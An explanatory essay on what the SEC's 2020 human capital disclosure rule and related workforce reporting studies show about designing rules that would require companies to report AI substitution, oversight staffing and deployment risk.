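# What Human Capital Disclosure Rules Teach About Requiring Firms to Report AI Deployment

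## What the human capital rules require, and what AI reporting would add

Human capital disclosure is what a company reports about its workforce, including its size, annual turnover, pay, training and workplace injuries. Since November 2020, public companies in the United States have had to include some of this in their annual reports, under a rule that lets each company choose most of the content. Other laws require specific workforce figures and leave little choice. Both approaches have been in use for several years, and their record is useful to anyone who wants companies to report the work they have handed to artificial intelligence, the staff who check that work, and the harm that could result.

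### The annual report and materiality

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) is the federal agency that regulates US securities markets. Companies with publicly traded shares file reports with it. The main one is Form 10-K, an annual report that contains the audited accounts and describes the business and its risks. The SEC's rules for everything outside the accounts are in Regulation S-K, where Item 101 covers the description of the business and Item 105 covers risk factors.

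Much of Regulation S-K applies only to material information, meaning information important enough that a reasonable investor would probably take it into account. In his *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), SEC chairman Paul Atkins tied materiality to decisions about whether to invest and how to vote. A company must report what is material, and a regulator who takes materiality seriously will be reluctant to require anything else. Atkins has ordered a review of the whole regulation on this ground, and he cites a 1976 Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Thurgood Marshall warned against burying shareholders in trivia.

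Disclosure rules can be principles-based or prescriptive. A principles-based rule states a general aim and lets the company decide what to report. For example, it might ask a company to describe how it manages its workforce, so far as that matters to the business. A prescriptive rule specifies the exact item to report, such as the percentage of employees who left during the year, and how to calculate it. The SEC uses both kinds, and its current leadership leans towards principles-based rules. Its rules on executive pay include some of its most detailed requirements, and in November 2026 it proposed loosening them in *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026).

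### From a headcount to Item 101(c)

Until 2020, the only workforce figure Item 101 required was the number of people a company employed. Some companies voluntarily split the number into full-time and part-time staff or mentioned union membership.

In July 2017 the Human Capital Management Coalition (2017), a group of institutional investors with $2.8 trillion in assets, petitioned the SEC to require more disclosure about workforces. It suggested nine categories of information: the workforce's demographics, stability, composition, skills, culture, health and safety, productivity and pay, plus human rights. It left the drafting of a rule to the SEC and asked it to consult everyone affected first, giving the most weight to what investors needed.

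The coalition had to show that this information was material, so it cited a Harvard review of 92 studies, most of which linked workforce policies to better financial results. These are associations, and profitable companies can more easily afford to train people, though some of the training studies tried to address this problem by measuring performance in later years. The coalition also made an argument that doesn't depend on the research. Investors were already sending companies many separate requests for workforce data, and a common rule would spare companies those requests and give the same data to investors too small to get an answer on their own.

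In August 2019 the SEC proposed adding human capital as a disclosure topic and dropping the required headcount. The agency summarised the replies in the release that accompanied its final rule, *Modernization of Regulation S-K Items 101, 103, and 105* (2020). CalPERS, the pension fund for California's public employees, and Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, were among the investors who wanted the rule to combine general principles with required figures. FedEx and a US Chamber of Commerce body supported the principles-based approach and warned that required figures might bring in immaterial information. The consulting firm Willis Towers Watson argued that the rule shouldn't promote comparability at all, since every company defines its workforce objectives in its own way.

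The SEC adopted the final rule on August 26, 2020, and it took effect that November. Item 101(c) now requires "a description of the registrant's human capital resources" (a registrant is a company that files with the SEC). The description must include the number of employees, which the SEC put back after the comments, and any measures or objectives "that the registrant focuses on in managing the business". The rule lists the development, attraction and retention of staff as examples of what such measures might address, and the SEC stressed that these are not mandates. Companies must disclose all of this, including headcount, only to the extent that it is material to an understanding of the business as a whole. The amendment history in *Subpart 229.100*, Deloitte's copy of the regulation, shows no change to the item since.

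So management decides both what is material and which measures it "focuses on". A company that doesn't track staff turnover has no turnover figure to report, and managers who would rather not publish a figure have some reason not to collect it. The SEC's answer is that companies must disclose turnover, or the number of part-time or contract workers, wherever it is material. But outsiders can't easily enforce that obligation when nobody has calculated the number.

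Smaller companies may follow a shorter list, which asks for total employees and full-time employees, again only if material. This is more specific than the full rule, which doesn't ask for the full-time number. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Proposes Simplified Filer Status Framework and Expanded Disclosure Relief* (2026), a law firm's summary, the SEC proposed in May 2026 to extend its small-company concessions to an estimated 81% of reporting companies. If the shorter list is among those concessions, the rule would require most US public companies to report only these two numbers, and only if material.

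### Why the SEC left the choice to companies

The SEC also declined to define "human capital". Some investors had asked for a definition, and one group proposed one based on people's competencies, experience and motivation to innovate. The agency said that the term may change over time and that companies in different industries use it differently. It refused to require particular measures for much the same reason, saying that what is worth measuring depends on the industry, the region, the company's strategy and the state of the economy. Jay Clayton, then the SEC's chairman, defended the approach as a way to get disclosure that fits each company's business, according to JD Supra's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Modernize Portions of Regulation S-K*.

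The agency had some evidence from that year, when its staff found that general requirements mostly produced detailed discussion of COVID-19 in companies' reports, including of workers' health and safety. This is fair evidence, but the pandemic was close to a best case because investors were asking about it, the staff were monitoring the filings closely, and they had published guidance on what to consider.

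The SEC acknowledged commenters' concern that reports would be less comparable, but argued that requiring set figures wouldn't fix this, because companies define and calculate workforce measures differently. It cited a 2020 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, that companies using the same framework for environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting still reported inconsistently. This seems to be weak support for the SEC's argument. Companies calculate turnover differently partly because no rule fixes the calculation, and inconsistent results under a loose framework don't show that a tight definition would also fail. The argument is stronger where nobody yet knows the right definition, which may well be true of work done by AI.

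The vote was three to two. Commissioner Allison Herren Lee dissented in *Regulation S-K and ESG Disclosures*. Her objection about omitted data is the most relevant to AI reporting. Hundreds of companies, perhaps thousands, published no data on the diversity of their workforce, and she asked whether readers should assume that managers at each one had carefully judged the data immaterial. Under a principles-based rule, readers can't tell whether a company omitted something because it judged the matter unimportant, never measured it, or preferred not to disclose it. Under a prescriptive rule, a missing figure is a violation that anyone can see.

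Lee also doubted that the SEC would police the omissions. The agency had issued guidance on climate risk in 2010, but she cited a search of its letters to companies between January 2017 and July 2019 that found only one asking for better climate disclosure. She would have voted for the human capital rule if it had added a few figures that companies commonly keep, on part-time versus full-time staff, workforce costs, turnover and diversity. At least on the workforce, then, the two sides were closer than their rhetoric suggests. The other dissenter, Caroline Crenshaw, suggested an outside advisory committee on ESG matters, according to Nareit, the trade association for real estate investment trusts. Business groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, welcomed the rule, as Thomson Reuters (2020) reported.

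Other workforce reporting rules give employers much less discretion over what they report. In Great Britain, employers with 250 or more staff must publish the gap between men's and women's pay, using government formulas. Under the US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, larger employers must usually give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff or plant closing. US nursing homes must send the federal government payroll-based records of the hours their care staff work.

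### What AI reporting would cover

A company could report many things about its use of AI, from the software it buys to the electricity it uses. Three of them closely resemble existing workforce and risk reporting.

AI substitution is the use of AI to do work that people once did or that the company would have hired people to do. The definition includes work the company would have hired for because a company can replace a great deal of labour without dismissing anyone, by leaving vacancies unfilled or growing without recruiting. Headcount alone can't show how much substitution has occurred. If a company's staff falls from 20,000 to 18,000, the cause might be AI, the sale of a division, or a move of work to contractors abroad. Investors would use a report on substitution to judge whether promised savings are real. Workers and unions would use it as a warning and in bargaining over retraining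 and pay. Statisticians would use it to add up the effect across an economy, and regulators would use it to prepare unemployment insurance and training programmes.

Oversight staffing is the people, and their working time, that a company assigns to review or correct AI systems. The definition includes time because a headcount alone can be badly misleading. Two hundred employees who each spend an hour a week checking an AI system's decisions amount to five full-time reviewers. The most likely readers of this figure are regulators in fields such as lending and health care, where a company may promise that a human looks at each decision. Reviewers could also use it to see whether their workload is unusual. For investors, oversight staffing is partly a cost and partly a sign of how many AI errors could go uncaught. Statisticians could use the figure to count some of the jobs that AI creates.

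Deployment risk is the harm or loss that may result from a company's use of AI in its operations or products. For example, a lender's model might wrongly refuse applicants, or an AI agent might delete customers' records. Item 105 already requires companies to discuss material risks in their 10-Ks, so existing law has a place for this item. However, George Georgiev, a law professor at the University of Miami, told the SEC in a comment letter (Georgiev 2026) that its May proposal would let about 81% of domestic registrants leave risk factors out of their periodic reports. Investors are the most obvious audience for information on deployment risk, but regulators could also use it to decide where to inspect, and workers could use it to learn about hazards in the systems they operate. It is the least useful of the three items for statisticians unless companies also count incidents.

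A materiality standard serves investors better than workers or statisticians. Suppose a company with 150,000 employees and $6 billion in annual profit uses AI to replace 600 call-centre jobs that cost $50,000 each. The company saves $30 million, or 0.5% of its profit, and the jobs are 0.4% of its workforce. A reasonable investor could ignore both numbers, but the change would matter a great deal to the 600 workers. It would also matter to statisticians if a thousand companies did the same, because AI would then have replaced 600,000 jobs. An SEC rule based on materiality would leave those jobs out of annual reports even if it worked as intended.

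The SEC does, however, instruct companies to consider quality as well as quantity when judging which facts about a business segment are material. For example, a matter with a small effect now may be material if management presents it as important to future profits. By the same reasoning, a company that tells shareholders its margins depend on AI would have trouble arguing that the first few hundred jobs it replaces with AI are immaterial.

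### When a report is informative

A report on any of these subjects is informative if readers can learn something specific about the company, compare it with others, and act on what they learn. A rule whose reports allow none of these produces symbolic compliance, in which companies meet the formal requirements without giving anyone usable information.

Readers learn nothing specific about a company from boilerplate, which is text that could appear in any company's filing, such as "We use AI responsibly and invest in our people." Specific disclosures may still not be comparable. A company might describe its AI reviewers in honest detail but count them in its own way, leaving readers unable to tell whether it has more or fewer than its competitors. A standard ratio allows comparison but may explain very little about why a company's number is high.

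An investor can act on last year's figures by selling shares or voting against a director, but a worker mostly needs to know about a change before it happens. A 10-K for a calendar year usually comes out the following February or March, so a job that AI took over in January may not show up there for thirteen months.

The Human Capital Management Coalition's 2017 petition describes a case where all of this worked. In 2013, Sycomore Asset Management, a French investment firm and coalition member, noticed that fatal accidents had risen at a company it partly owned. French law required the company to report the number. Sycomore then learned from a former safety manager that deep budget cuts had put workers under more pressure, and it sold its stake shortly before the share price began to fall. This is a single case, and the coalition chose it to support its argument. The accident count was crude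 and didn't explain why accidents had risen, but it was useful because it was specific to one company, could be compared with the previous year's, and came early enough for an analyst to ask someone what had happened.

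## What companies wrote when they could choose what to report

A regulator that lets companies choose what to report depends on investors to penalise the ones that keep quiet. Economists call the argument that this should work "unravelling". It is probably the best theoretical defence of a principles-based rule, but workforce reporting meets few of the conditions it requires.

### Why silence should unravel

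Suppose three companies lose 10%, 20% and 30% of their staff in a year, and investors prefer lower turnover. Investors know the three figures but not which company has which. If no company publishes its figure, investors assume the average, 20%, for all three. The company with 10% turnover then publishes, because its real figure is better than the assumed one. Investors now know that the other two have 20% and 30%, so they assume 25% for each, which gives the company with 20% turnover a reason to publish as well. Investors can then work out that the remaining company has 30% turnover.

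If this is right, the SEC doesn't need to require turnover figures, since investors will get them anyway. But the argument assumes that publishing costs nothing, that investors know every company has a figure to publish, and that a company publishing this year can stop next year.

Suppose instead that each percentage point of turnover investors assume lowers a company's value by $1 million, and that collecting and publishing the figure costs $7 million. The company with 10% turnover still publishes, because it gains $10 million when investors stop assuming 20%. The company with 20% turnover would gain only $5 million by correcting an assumed 25%, so it doesn't publish. Unravelling stops after one step, and investors can't tell the average company from the worst one.

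These costs can be large. Bourveau, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Human Capital Disclosures*, interviewed 20 people who work on workforce reporting at 16 US public companies. Interviewees at eight companies said collecting data across countries was a serious difficulty, and some interviewees thought a uniform personnel system would cost tens of millions of dollars. Publishing can also bring lawsuits, and people at 11 companies said this risk made them less willing to disclose, especially on diversity.

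Now suppose that some companies don't know their turnover. There are six companies, two each at 10%, 20% and 30%, and only one in each pair has calculated its rate. The two that know their rate is 10% or 20% publish it. The other four stay silent, and their real rates are 10%, 20%, 30% and 30%, an average of 22.5%. Investors who understand this will assume 22.5% for each silent company. The company that knows its rate is 30% therefore looks 7.5 points better than it is, because investors can't distinguish it from companies that haven't calculated their rates. The example shows why readers couldn't interpret missing diversity data, as Commissioner Lee complained. The problem is likely to be worse for AI substitution, which a company can't work out from its headcount.

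Publishing a figure also commits a company to keep publishing it. A company with 10% turnover this year may expect 20% next year, and if it publishes once and then stops, investors will guess why. People at half of the 16 companies said this influenced what they published. "Once we start, we have to continue," one head of pay and benefits told Bourveau and colleagues. The commitment matters because investors give some benefit of the doubt to a company that has never published the figure, and the company loses that if it starts and then stops.

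Workplace safety is a good test of this, because a lower injury rate is clearly better and companies report injuries to a federal regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Bourveau and colleagues matched some of OSHA's records to companies' 10-Ks. A one-point higher injury rate went with a 4.5-point lower chance that a company published any safety figure. Injury rates had no such relationship with whether companies published figures on other subjects, which suggests that these companies were withholding a bad number rather than disclosing less in general. When the researchers asked, people at 12 of the 16 companies said they would be unwilling to publish information that made the company look bad.

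### Longer text with few numbers

*Human Capital Disclosure* (Gordon, Larcker, Yu et al., 2021) examines the first 100 annual reports that companies worth at least $1 billion filed under the rule after November 2020. It covers the earliest filers because they had no examples to follow. The median workforce description grew from 84 words to 782, although a fifth of the companies left theirs largely unchanged. More than half (57%) gave no figure beyond the headcount and union numbers that companies had reported before the rule. The most common new figures were on gender, in 24% of reports, while 14% gave staff tenure or voluntary turnover and 12% gave injury rates.

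The mower manufacturer Toro wrote "We provide robust compensation and benefits" and followed it with a long list of benefits that many other large US employers offer. The truck maker Navistar reported 0.92 recordable injuries for every 100 employees, which a reader could compare with another manufacturer's rate or with Navistar's own the next year. The researchers also praise the homebuilder D.R. Horton for reporting that its executives and regional presidents had an average tenure of 27 years. This figure is specific and presumably true, but it doesn't measure turnover among the rest of the staff. It also shows how a company can meet a demand for numbers by choosing a flattering one.

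Ordinary caution explains a lot of the boilerplate. Companies face legal liability for misleading statements in a 10-K, and a number may turn out to be wrong. A vague claim, such as that benefits are "robust", would be hard to prove false. A cautious company can also see from other companies' filings what kind of text has caused no trouble. People at 13 of the 16 companies in the interview study said they used their peers' reports as guidance, and people at ten were unsure what to disclose.

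If companies copy one another, later reports should resemble each other more than early ones. Demers, Wang and Wu (2022), in *Research related to human capital disclosure requirements*, tested this on the first reports that 3,668 companies filed under the rule, from November 2020 to November 2021. They extracted the workforce text by hand and wrote software to measure it. They measured tone by counting words from standard lists of positive and negative financial terms, and specificity by the share of words that name something definite, such as a place, organisation, date or sum of money. They also calculated the share of the text made up of numbers.

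The median human capital disclosure had 430 words, and 16% of the companies wrote fewer than 100. At the median, numbers made up 2.6% of the text. Companies used nearly four positive words for every negative one, while the rest of the business description in the same reports was slightly negative in tone.

Companies that filed later in the year wrote longer and more positive text, and their reports were more alike. They also used proportionally fewer numbers, though this result is significant only by the loosest of the usual statistical standards. Demers, Wang and Wu told the SEC in their covering letter that later reports were less specific, but in their results the drop isn't statistically significant. Each company appears only once, so the trend comes from comparing early filers with different companies that filed later, though the researchers adjusted for size, profitability, ownership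 and other factors. Their conclusion that companies learned to comply in appearance is plausible, but it remains an inference.

Investor pressure, which is supposed to drive unravelling, didn't seem to help much. Companies with more institutional ownership wrote longer and more positive text, but it was no more specific. The text was also no more specific in industries that depend heavily on their employees.

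### The figures companies chose to publish

Bourveau and colleagues provide the best evidence on how many companies reported workforce figures. They read 12,356 annual reports that 2,395 companies filed between 2018 and 2023 and recorded the workforce figures by hand, excluding total headcount. The share of companies giving at least one such figure rose from 40% before the rule to 72% after it, and almost all of the increase came in the first year. More than 85% of companies added a section with "human capital" in its title, which fewer than 1% had before.

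Most of the growth came from two subjects, diversity and turnover. The share of companies publishing diversity figures rose from under 2% to 35% by 2023, and the share publishing turnover figures rose from under 2% to 20%. Reporting of pay, safety and training figures, which investors had also asked for, rose only modestly. The researchers warn against crediting the rule with all of the growth, since the pandemic and the Black Lives Matter protests had drawn attention to the same subjects.

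Many of the figures weren't new either. Large employers already reported the race and gender of their staff to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, and many reported injuries to OSHA. The share of companies that put at least one figure already required by an agency in the 10-K rose from almost nothing to nearly 40%. The share with at least one figure that no agency required rose less, from almost 40% to 60%. Investors still gained, because most companies had kept their EEOC filings private. But the rule increased reporting most for figures that companies already had to collect, and no agency yet requires them to count the work they have given to AI.

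Companies didn't settle on a common set of figures. The Sustainability Accounting Standards Board (SASB), a private standard-setter, recommends an average of four workforce figures per industry, but companies that published any of these published an average of 1.4 in 2023. Of the 219 figures the board recommends, only 13 appeared in the reports of more than a quarter of the relevant companies before the rule, and 16 did afterwards. Reporting hardly changed in the three years after the rule, although companies could read each other's reports. Even when two companies reported the same item, they might define it differently.

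The interviews suggest why. People at 15 of the 16 companies said they used the rule's flexibility to present their workforce favourably. An insurance company's personnel chief said that a company with poor figures on women and "terrific statistics on minority representation" would publish the minority figures. A reader who sees only those can't tell that the company left out the figures on women.

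### What companies dropped in 2025 and 2026

The law firm Gibson Dunn has surveyed workforce reporting since the rule's first year, and its surveys show how quickly companies can stop publishing figures they chose to report. The first, *Discussing Human Capital* (2021), covered the reports of 451 companies in the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It found that 82% described a commitment to diversity, but only 41% gave figures on gender and 35% on race. Fewer than 13% gave a turnover rate, and about a quarter gave no figure except headcount.

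Later editions cover the S&P 100, a smaller group of very large companies. For a while, the disclosures changed little. According to *TheCorporateCounsel.net*'s summary of the third survey, *Human Capital Management* (2023), 48% of companies lengthened their text that year and 48% shortened it. In Gibson Dunn's *Four Years of Evolving Form 10-K Human Capital Disclosures* (2024), COVID-19 and diversity targets had become among the least common topics.

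The large cuts came in 2025. Gibson Dunn's *Five Years of Evolving Form 10-K Human Capital Disclosures* (2026), the newest edition, reports that 85% of companies had shortened their text and 72% covered fewer topics. The table gives the share of S&P 100 companies that included each item in their workforce reporting.

| Item | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Any text on diversity or inclusion | 97% | 81% |
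| Figures on gender | 59% | 28% |
| Figures on race or ethnicity | 55% | 26% |
| Figures on pay gaps | 19% | 11% |
| Diversity goals or targets | 12% | 3% |
| Turnover rate | 20% | 19% |

The wording also changed. Forty-nine of these companies used the phrase "diversity, equity and inclusion" or its abbreviations a total of 170 times in 2024. In 2025, three companies used the phrase a total of five times, and none used the abbreviations. The word "merit" appeared five times in 2024 and 21 times in 2025.

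Companies continued to drop diversity disclosures in 2026. In *Evolving Legal and Regulatory Dynamics for DEI Challenges and its Impact*, Delikat, Goldsmith and Goudy of the law firm Orrick looked at the 417 S&P 500 companies that filed in the first three months of the year. Only 55% included anything on diversity, compared with 97% of the index in 2024. They link the change to legal pressure. Two presidential orders made federal contractors certify that they don't run unlawful diversity programmes. In February 2026 the head of the EEOC wrote to the 500 largest US companies to warn them about such programmes. In April IBM, without admitting liability, paid more than $17 million to settle allegations that included linking executives' bonuses to demographic targets. A company could reasonably fear that publishing a target, or even a percentage, would prompt an investigation.

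Companies were still collecting the figures they stopped publishing, since they had to compile race and gender data for the EEOC in any case. In 2024, more than half of the S&P 100 had considered the data worth publishing. It is unlikely that the data stopped being material to investors at so many companies within a year. Companies stopped publishing the figures because they had more to lose by doing so.

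The decline of COVID-19 as a topic looks much the same in a survey. In 2021, 67% of S&P 500 companies discussed it, and by 2024 few S&P 100 companies did. The flexible rule worked well here, because the pandemic had stopped mattering to most businesses and companies could drop outdated text without waiting for the SEC to amend the rule. But a reader who sees only that a topic has disappeared can't tell whether it became unimportant or became dangerous to discuss.

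Companies could easily start reporting how many jobs AI has replaced and then stop, as they did with diversity figures. A company might volunteer the number while investors are rewarding it for cutting costs, and drop it when unions or politicians start quoting it. A fixed requirement would prevent this unless the government repealed it. The SEC considered requiring fixed workforce figures. A more prescriptive rule was on its agenda from 2021 until 2025, and its investor advisory committee recommended one in September 2023. Gibson Dunn doesn't expect the item to return under the current administration.

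### What the flexible rule achieved

Georgiev (2025), in *Human Capital Disclosure & Corporate Governance*, calls the 2020 rule long overdue but notes that critics objected from the start to its "modest scope and lax design". The case for the rule is better than this criticism suggests, and the strongest evidence comes from studies that compared what companies wrote with what happened to their staff.

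Dey, Haslag and colleagues (2025), in *Human Capital Disclosure and Workforce Turnover*, used 8.6 million career histories to track when people joined and left each company. They counted the sentences in 10-Ks about attracting and retaining employees and used a language model to classify their tone. When a company began losing staff faster, its later reports contained more of these sentences, and their tone was more negative. The text was therefore not pure boilerplate. The link was stronger at companies with mostly high-skilled staff, where departures do more damage. The evidence covers a long period, so it isn't specific to the 2020 rule, but it shows that managers often wrote about staff losses without being asked for a figure.

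*Human Capital Disclosure* (2022), an earlier version of Dey and colleagues' study published on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, found that statements about attracting and retaining staff increased by 40% after the rule. The rise was largest at companies that had previously said less than a statistical model predicted for companies like them. A regulator would hope for this, since investors know least about those companies. Some of the larger rise may be arithmetic, because a company that has written almost nothing has the most room to write more.

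The researchers also compared the 2020 rule, which made companies describe their workforce, with a 2005 SEC rule that made them list their material risks. Both rules led companies to write more about turnover, and most of the increase again came from companies that had said little before. The tone became more cautionary after the 2005 rule and more positive after the 2020 rule. Where a regulator puts AI reporting in the annual report may therefore affect what companies write about it. The risk section also contains boilerplate, including about AI.

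The SEC's other main argument was that flexible text can fit the business, and some evidence supports this. In Gibson Dunn's first survey, 85% of manufacturers discussed workplace safety, compared with 53% of all companies. Retailers were more than twice as likely as other companies to separate full-time from part-time staff. In 2025, 38% of technology companies in the S&P 100 gave a turnover rate, twice the share for the whole group. A single required list would fit these companies less well. But only 36% of the retailers gave the split between full-time and part-time staff, which is one of the most basic facts about a shop's workforce. Differences between industries can't explain why some retailers gave this figure and others didn't.

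### How far the findings conflict

Demers, Wang and Wu describe disclosures that were mostly praise and grew more alike as the year went on. Bourveau and colleagues found that far more companies published numbers, and Dey and colleagues found that what companies wrote followed real changes in their workforce. The researchers measured different things, so these results conflict less than they seem to.

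A company might have had 84 words and two numbers in its workforce text before the rule, and 782 words and ten numbers afterwards. Bourveau and colleagues would record that it published more figures. Demers, Wang and Wu would record that numbers fell from 2.4% of its text to 1.3%, and would score the new version as less informative. An investor who wants the figures is better off, although they take longer to find. The findings on tone can be reconciled in a similar way. A company can average four positive words for every negative one and still write more negatively in a year when many employees leave.

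Dey and colleagues treat more sentences about retention as more transparency, while Demers, Wang and Wu treat extra words without extra numbers as a possible sign of obfuscation. The evidence favours Dey and colleagues on turnover, because they checked what companies wrote against what happened. The researchers made no similar check on most other subjects, such as culture and training, so length alone proves little there.

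Demers, Wang and Wu compared the words in each pair of reports, giving extra weight to unusual words, and scored each pair from zero (no words in common) to one (identical text). The average score was 0.10, and it was barely higher for companies in the same industry. The researchers point out that the low scores could be good, because companies weren't simply copying each other, or bad, because investors can't easily compare reports with so little in common.

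Neither reading is safe, because the score measures wording, while usefulness depends on content. If two companies report voluntary turnover of 12% and 27% in nearly identical sentences, a reader learns a great deal from the difference. Two companies that praise their own culture in different words will get a low score, even though the reader learns nothing.

The share of a report's text made up of numbers is also an imperfect measure. After adjusting for other differences, Demers, Wang and Wu found that this share was about 6.5 percentage points higher in reports of under 100 words than in longer ones, probably because a very short report contains little more than the headcount. A company that writes one sentence giving its number of employees therefore scores higher on this measure than a company that publishes a page with injury rates and turnover.

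Checking reports against an outside record, such as the career histories Dey and colleagues used, is a better test. Share prices offer another, since they may show whether investors used the information. But career histories couldn't be used to check reports of AI substitution, because they don't show whether software took over a departed employee's work.

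## Why the figures could not be compared

The 2020 rule let companies choose how to calculate their workforce figures, so two companies could report the same item in ways that readers could not compare. Figures are comparable when they mean the same thing across companies and years. For a rate such as staff turnover, companies must use the same definition (does turnover mean people who quit, or everyone who left?), population (does it include part-time, foreign or agency staff?), period, denominator and format.

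### One company, several turnover rates

Suppose a garden retailer has 1,000 permanent and 200 seasonal staff. In one year 120 permanent employees quit, the retailer dismisses another 60, and 180 seasonal contracts end. If it divides the 120 who quit by its permanent staff, its turnover rate is 12%. If it adds the dismissals, the rate is 18%. If it counts every exit and divides by all 1,200 staff, the rate is 30%.

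All three rates are reasonable, but they measure different things. The 12% measures how many permanent staff chose to leave, the 18% how many permanent jobs the retailer may have to refill, and the 30% roughly how much hiring it has to do. A second retailer with 1,000 permanent staff and no seasonal staff, where 150 people quit and nobody was dismissed, has a rate of 15% under all three definitions. It looks worse than the first retailer if the first publishes 12%, and better if the first publishes 18%.

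Organisations that collect turnover data don't agree on a definition either. S&P Global, whose annual sustainability assessment covers about 14,000 companies, measures voluntary turnover as a share of total employees, and by that measure the first retailer's rate would be 10%. The benchmark in PwC's *Voluntary Separation Rate* also counts retirements and candidates who accepted a job but withdrew before starting. If the retailer also had ten of each, its rate would be 14% of permanent staff. The rate also depends on the period over which headcount is averaged. If the 200 seasonal staff work only three months of the year, they add 50 to the year's average headcount instead of 200, and the rate for all exits rises from 30% to 34%.

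The international standards body ISO (2021) published a technical specification that defines turnover and retention measures companies could use in external reports, but the SEC's rule doesn't require anyone to follow it.

Many companies also leave part of their workforce out of the turnover rates they publish. *Human Capital* (Morrison, 2025) gives figures from ISS Corporate, which collects data on companies' governance. In the Americas, 25% of companies disclosed a turnover rate and another 8% disclosed one for only some of their employees, so about a quarter of the companies that published any rate left some staff out of it. In Asia Pacific the shares were 43% and 28%, so more companies published a rate, but a larger proportion of those rates were partial.

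Even simple facts can be hard to compare when firms report them in different formats. Bourveau and colleagues contrast two 10-Ks for 2020. The outsourcing company EXL Service gave only the total percentages of women and of "racially/ethnically diverse individuals", while Eastern Bankshares published tables by gender and race, split by seniority and new hires.

The researchers also built an index of how much companies in an industry publish the same figures. They took each figure's share of all the figures published, squared the shares and added them up. The index is 1 if every company publishes the same single figure, and 0.25 if four figures are equally common. It fell sharply after the 2020 rule, including among companies that had already published figures before it. Much of the fall came from companies adding new figures, so it partly reflects more information. But the index then stayed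 flat for three years, and that lack of convergence is harder to excuse.

### What the SEC's advisers wanted to fix

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the agency on investors' interests, voted in September 2023 to recommend fixed workforce figures. Two members abstained, according to Cooley PubCo (2023), a law firm's blog. The committee wanted four additions to Item 101(c):

- the number of people the company employs, split into full-time, part-time and contingent workers (such as contractors)
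- turnover, or a comparable measure of how stable the workforce is
- the total cost of the workforce, split into the main components of pay
- enough demographic data to show how the company finds and develops new sources of talent

The first item has the strongest case, because even the required headcounts weren't comparable. Some companies left out workers abroad. Many left out contingent workers, although SEC staff had issued guidance in 2008 telling industries that rely on contractors to include them. The committee argued that the split is also informative, since a company that moves many employees to part-time work may be scaling back.

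The committee noted that labour is probably most companies' largest operating cost, yet only about 15% of S&P 500 companies disclosed how much they spent on it. Investors need the number most at companies that lose money. Accounting rules treat spending on staff as an expense, so a company that hires researchers for future products can look the same as one that overspends. The committee therefore also wanted managers to state, in the part of the 10-K where they explain their results, how much of their labour cost they regard as an investment and why.

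The committee cited research linking turnover to financial performance, and praised turnover as a number investors can compare across companies. But its wording, "turnover or comparable workforce stability metrics", would have let the garden retailer publish any of its rates. This isn't a serious fault in a recommendation, since the agency drafts the rule, but a rule that copied the wording would have produced more numbers that were little easier to compare. Commissioner Jaime Lizárraga (Lizárraga 2023) supported the idea and wanted "standardized, comparable information". The SEC never proposed the rule.

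### Employee pay in the accounts

One of the four items, employee pay, is due to be disclosed under a separate US accounting standard, ASU 2024-03, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) issued in November 2024. US income statements usually group costs by purpose, such as cost of sales or administration, so employee pay is spread across several lines and not shown separately. Deloitte's *Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* explains that public companies will have to add a table to the notes to their accounts that splits those lines into purchases of inventory, employee compensation, depreciation, amortisation of intangible assets, and depletion of natural resources.

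Suppose the garden retailer reports $90 million for cost of sales and $40 million for selling and administration. The new table might show that employee pay makes up $20 million of the first and $15 million of the second, so investors could see for the first time that the retailer spends $35 million on staff. They still couldn't confidently work out average pay without an equally well-defined headcount, because $35 million is $35,000 a head for 1,000 staff and about $29,000 for 1,200.

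The standard applies to financial years that begin after December 15, 2026, and to quarterly reports a year later, according to Accounting Today's *FASB clarifies date of disaggregation standard*. A company whose financial year is the calendar year will therefore publish its first table in early 2028. It doesn't have to recalculate earlier years, so many investors will have to wait until 2029 to compare two years.

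Even this standard leaves some definitions to companies. They must disclose their total selling expenses and how they define them (EY, 2024). According to the CHRO Association, a group for heads of personnel, the advisory committee had complained that FASB's 2023 proposal defined "employee" too narrowly because it left out independent contractors. Accountants also had many questions. Deloitte was still adding to its *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* in September 2026, almost two years after FASB issued the standard.

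The table will help a little in identifying AI substitution. The company in the earlier example that replaced 600 call-centre jobs with AI would report $30 million less in employee pay. Moving the jobs to an outside contractor would produce the same fall, since none of the five categories is specific to contractors' fees or to AI.

### The EU's own-workforce standard

The European Union has gone furthest in fixing definitions. One of its European Sustainability Reporting Standards, ESRS S1, covers a company's own workforce. The revised text is in *ESRS S1* (2026) by EFRAG, the body that drafts the standards for the European Commission. Companies must report how many employees they have by gender and in the countries where they employ the most people, and how many are permanent, temporary or on contracts without guaranteed hours. They must also report the turnover of permanent staff, the share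 of staff covered by collective bargaining agreements, training hours, workplace accidents, the gender pay gap, and the ratio of the highest pay to the median.

The standard also has formulas. For turnover, a company adds up the employees who leave voluntarily or because of dismissal, retirement or death, and divides by "the average employee headcount". The garden retailer can no longer report 12%, because the formula includes dismissals, or 30%, because the rate covers only permanent staff. Its turnover is 18% if the headcount is also limited to permanent staff, and 15% if it includes all staff. The formula doesn't specify which, though the first reading seems more natural. So a definition can remove most of the variation and still leave a difference of three percentage points.

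Some of the remaining flexibility is deliberate. Companies may count employees on each type of contract by headcount or by full-time equivalents, and they use each country's legal definition of a permanent or temporary employee. They may use their own definition of top management if they disclose it. In each case they must explain their method. The suggested tables have columns for the current and previous year, but companies may report the figures in text instead.

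Even precisely defined figures can be hard to compare if they use different units. EU companies calculate accidents per million hours worked, which is about what 500 full-time employees work in a year. The truck maker Navistar's 0.92 injuries per 100 employees would be about 4.6 per million hours. A reader who missed the difference in units would think that an EU manufacturer with the same safety record was five times as dangerous.

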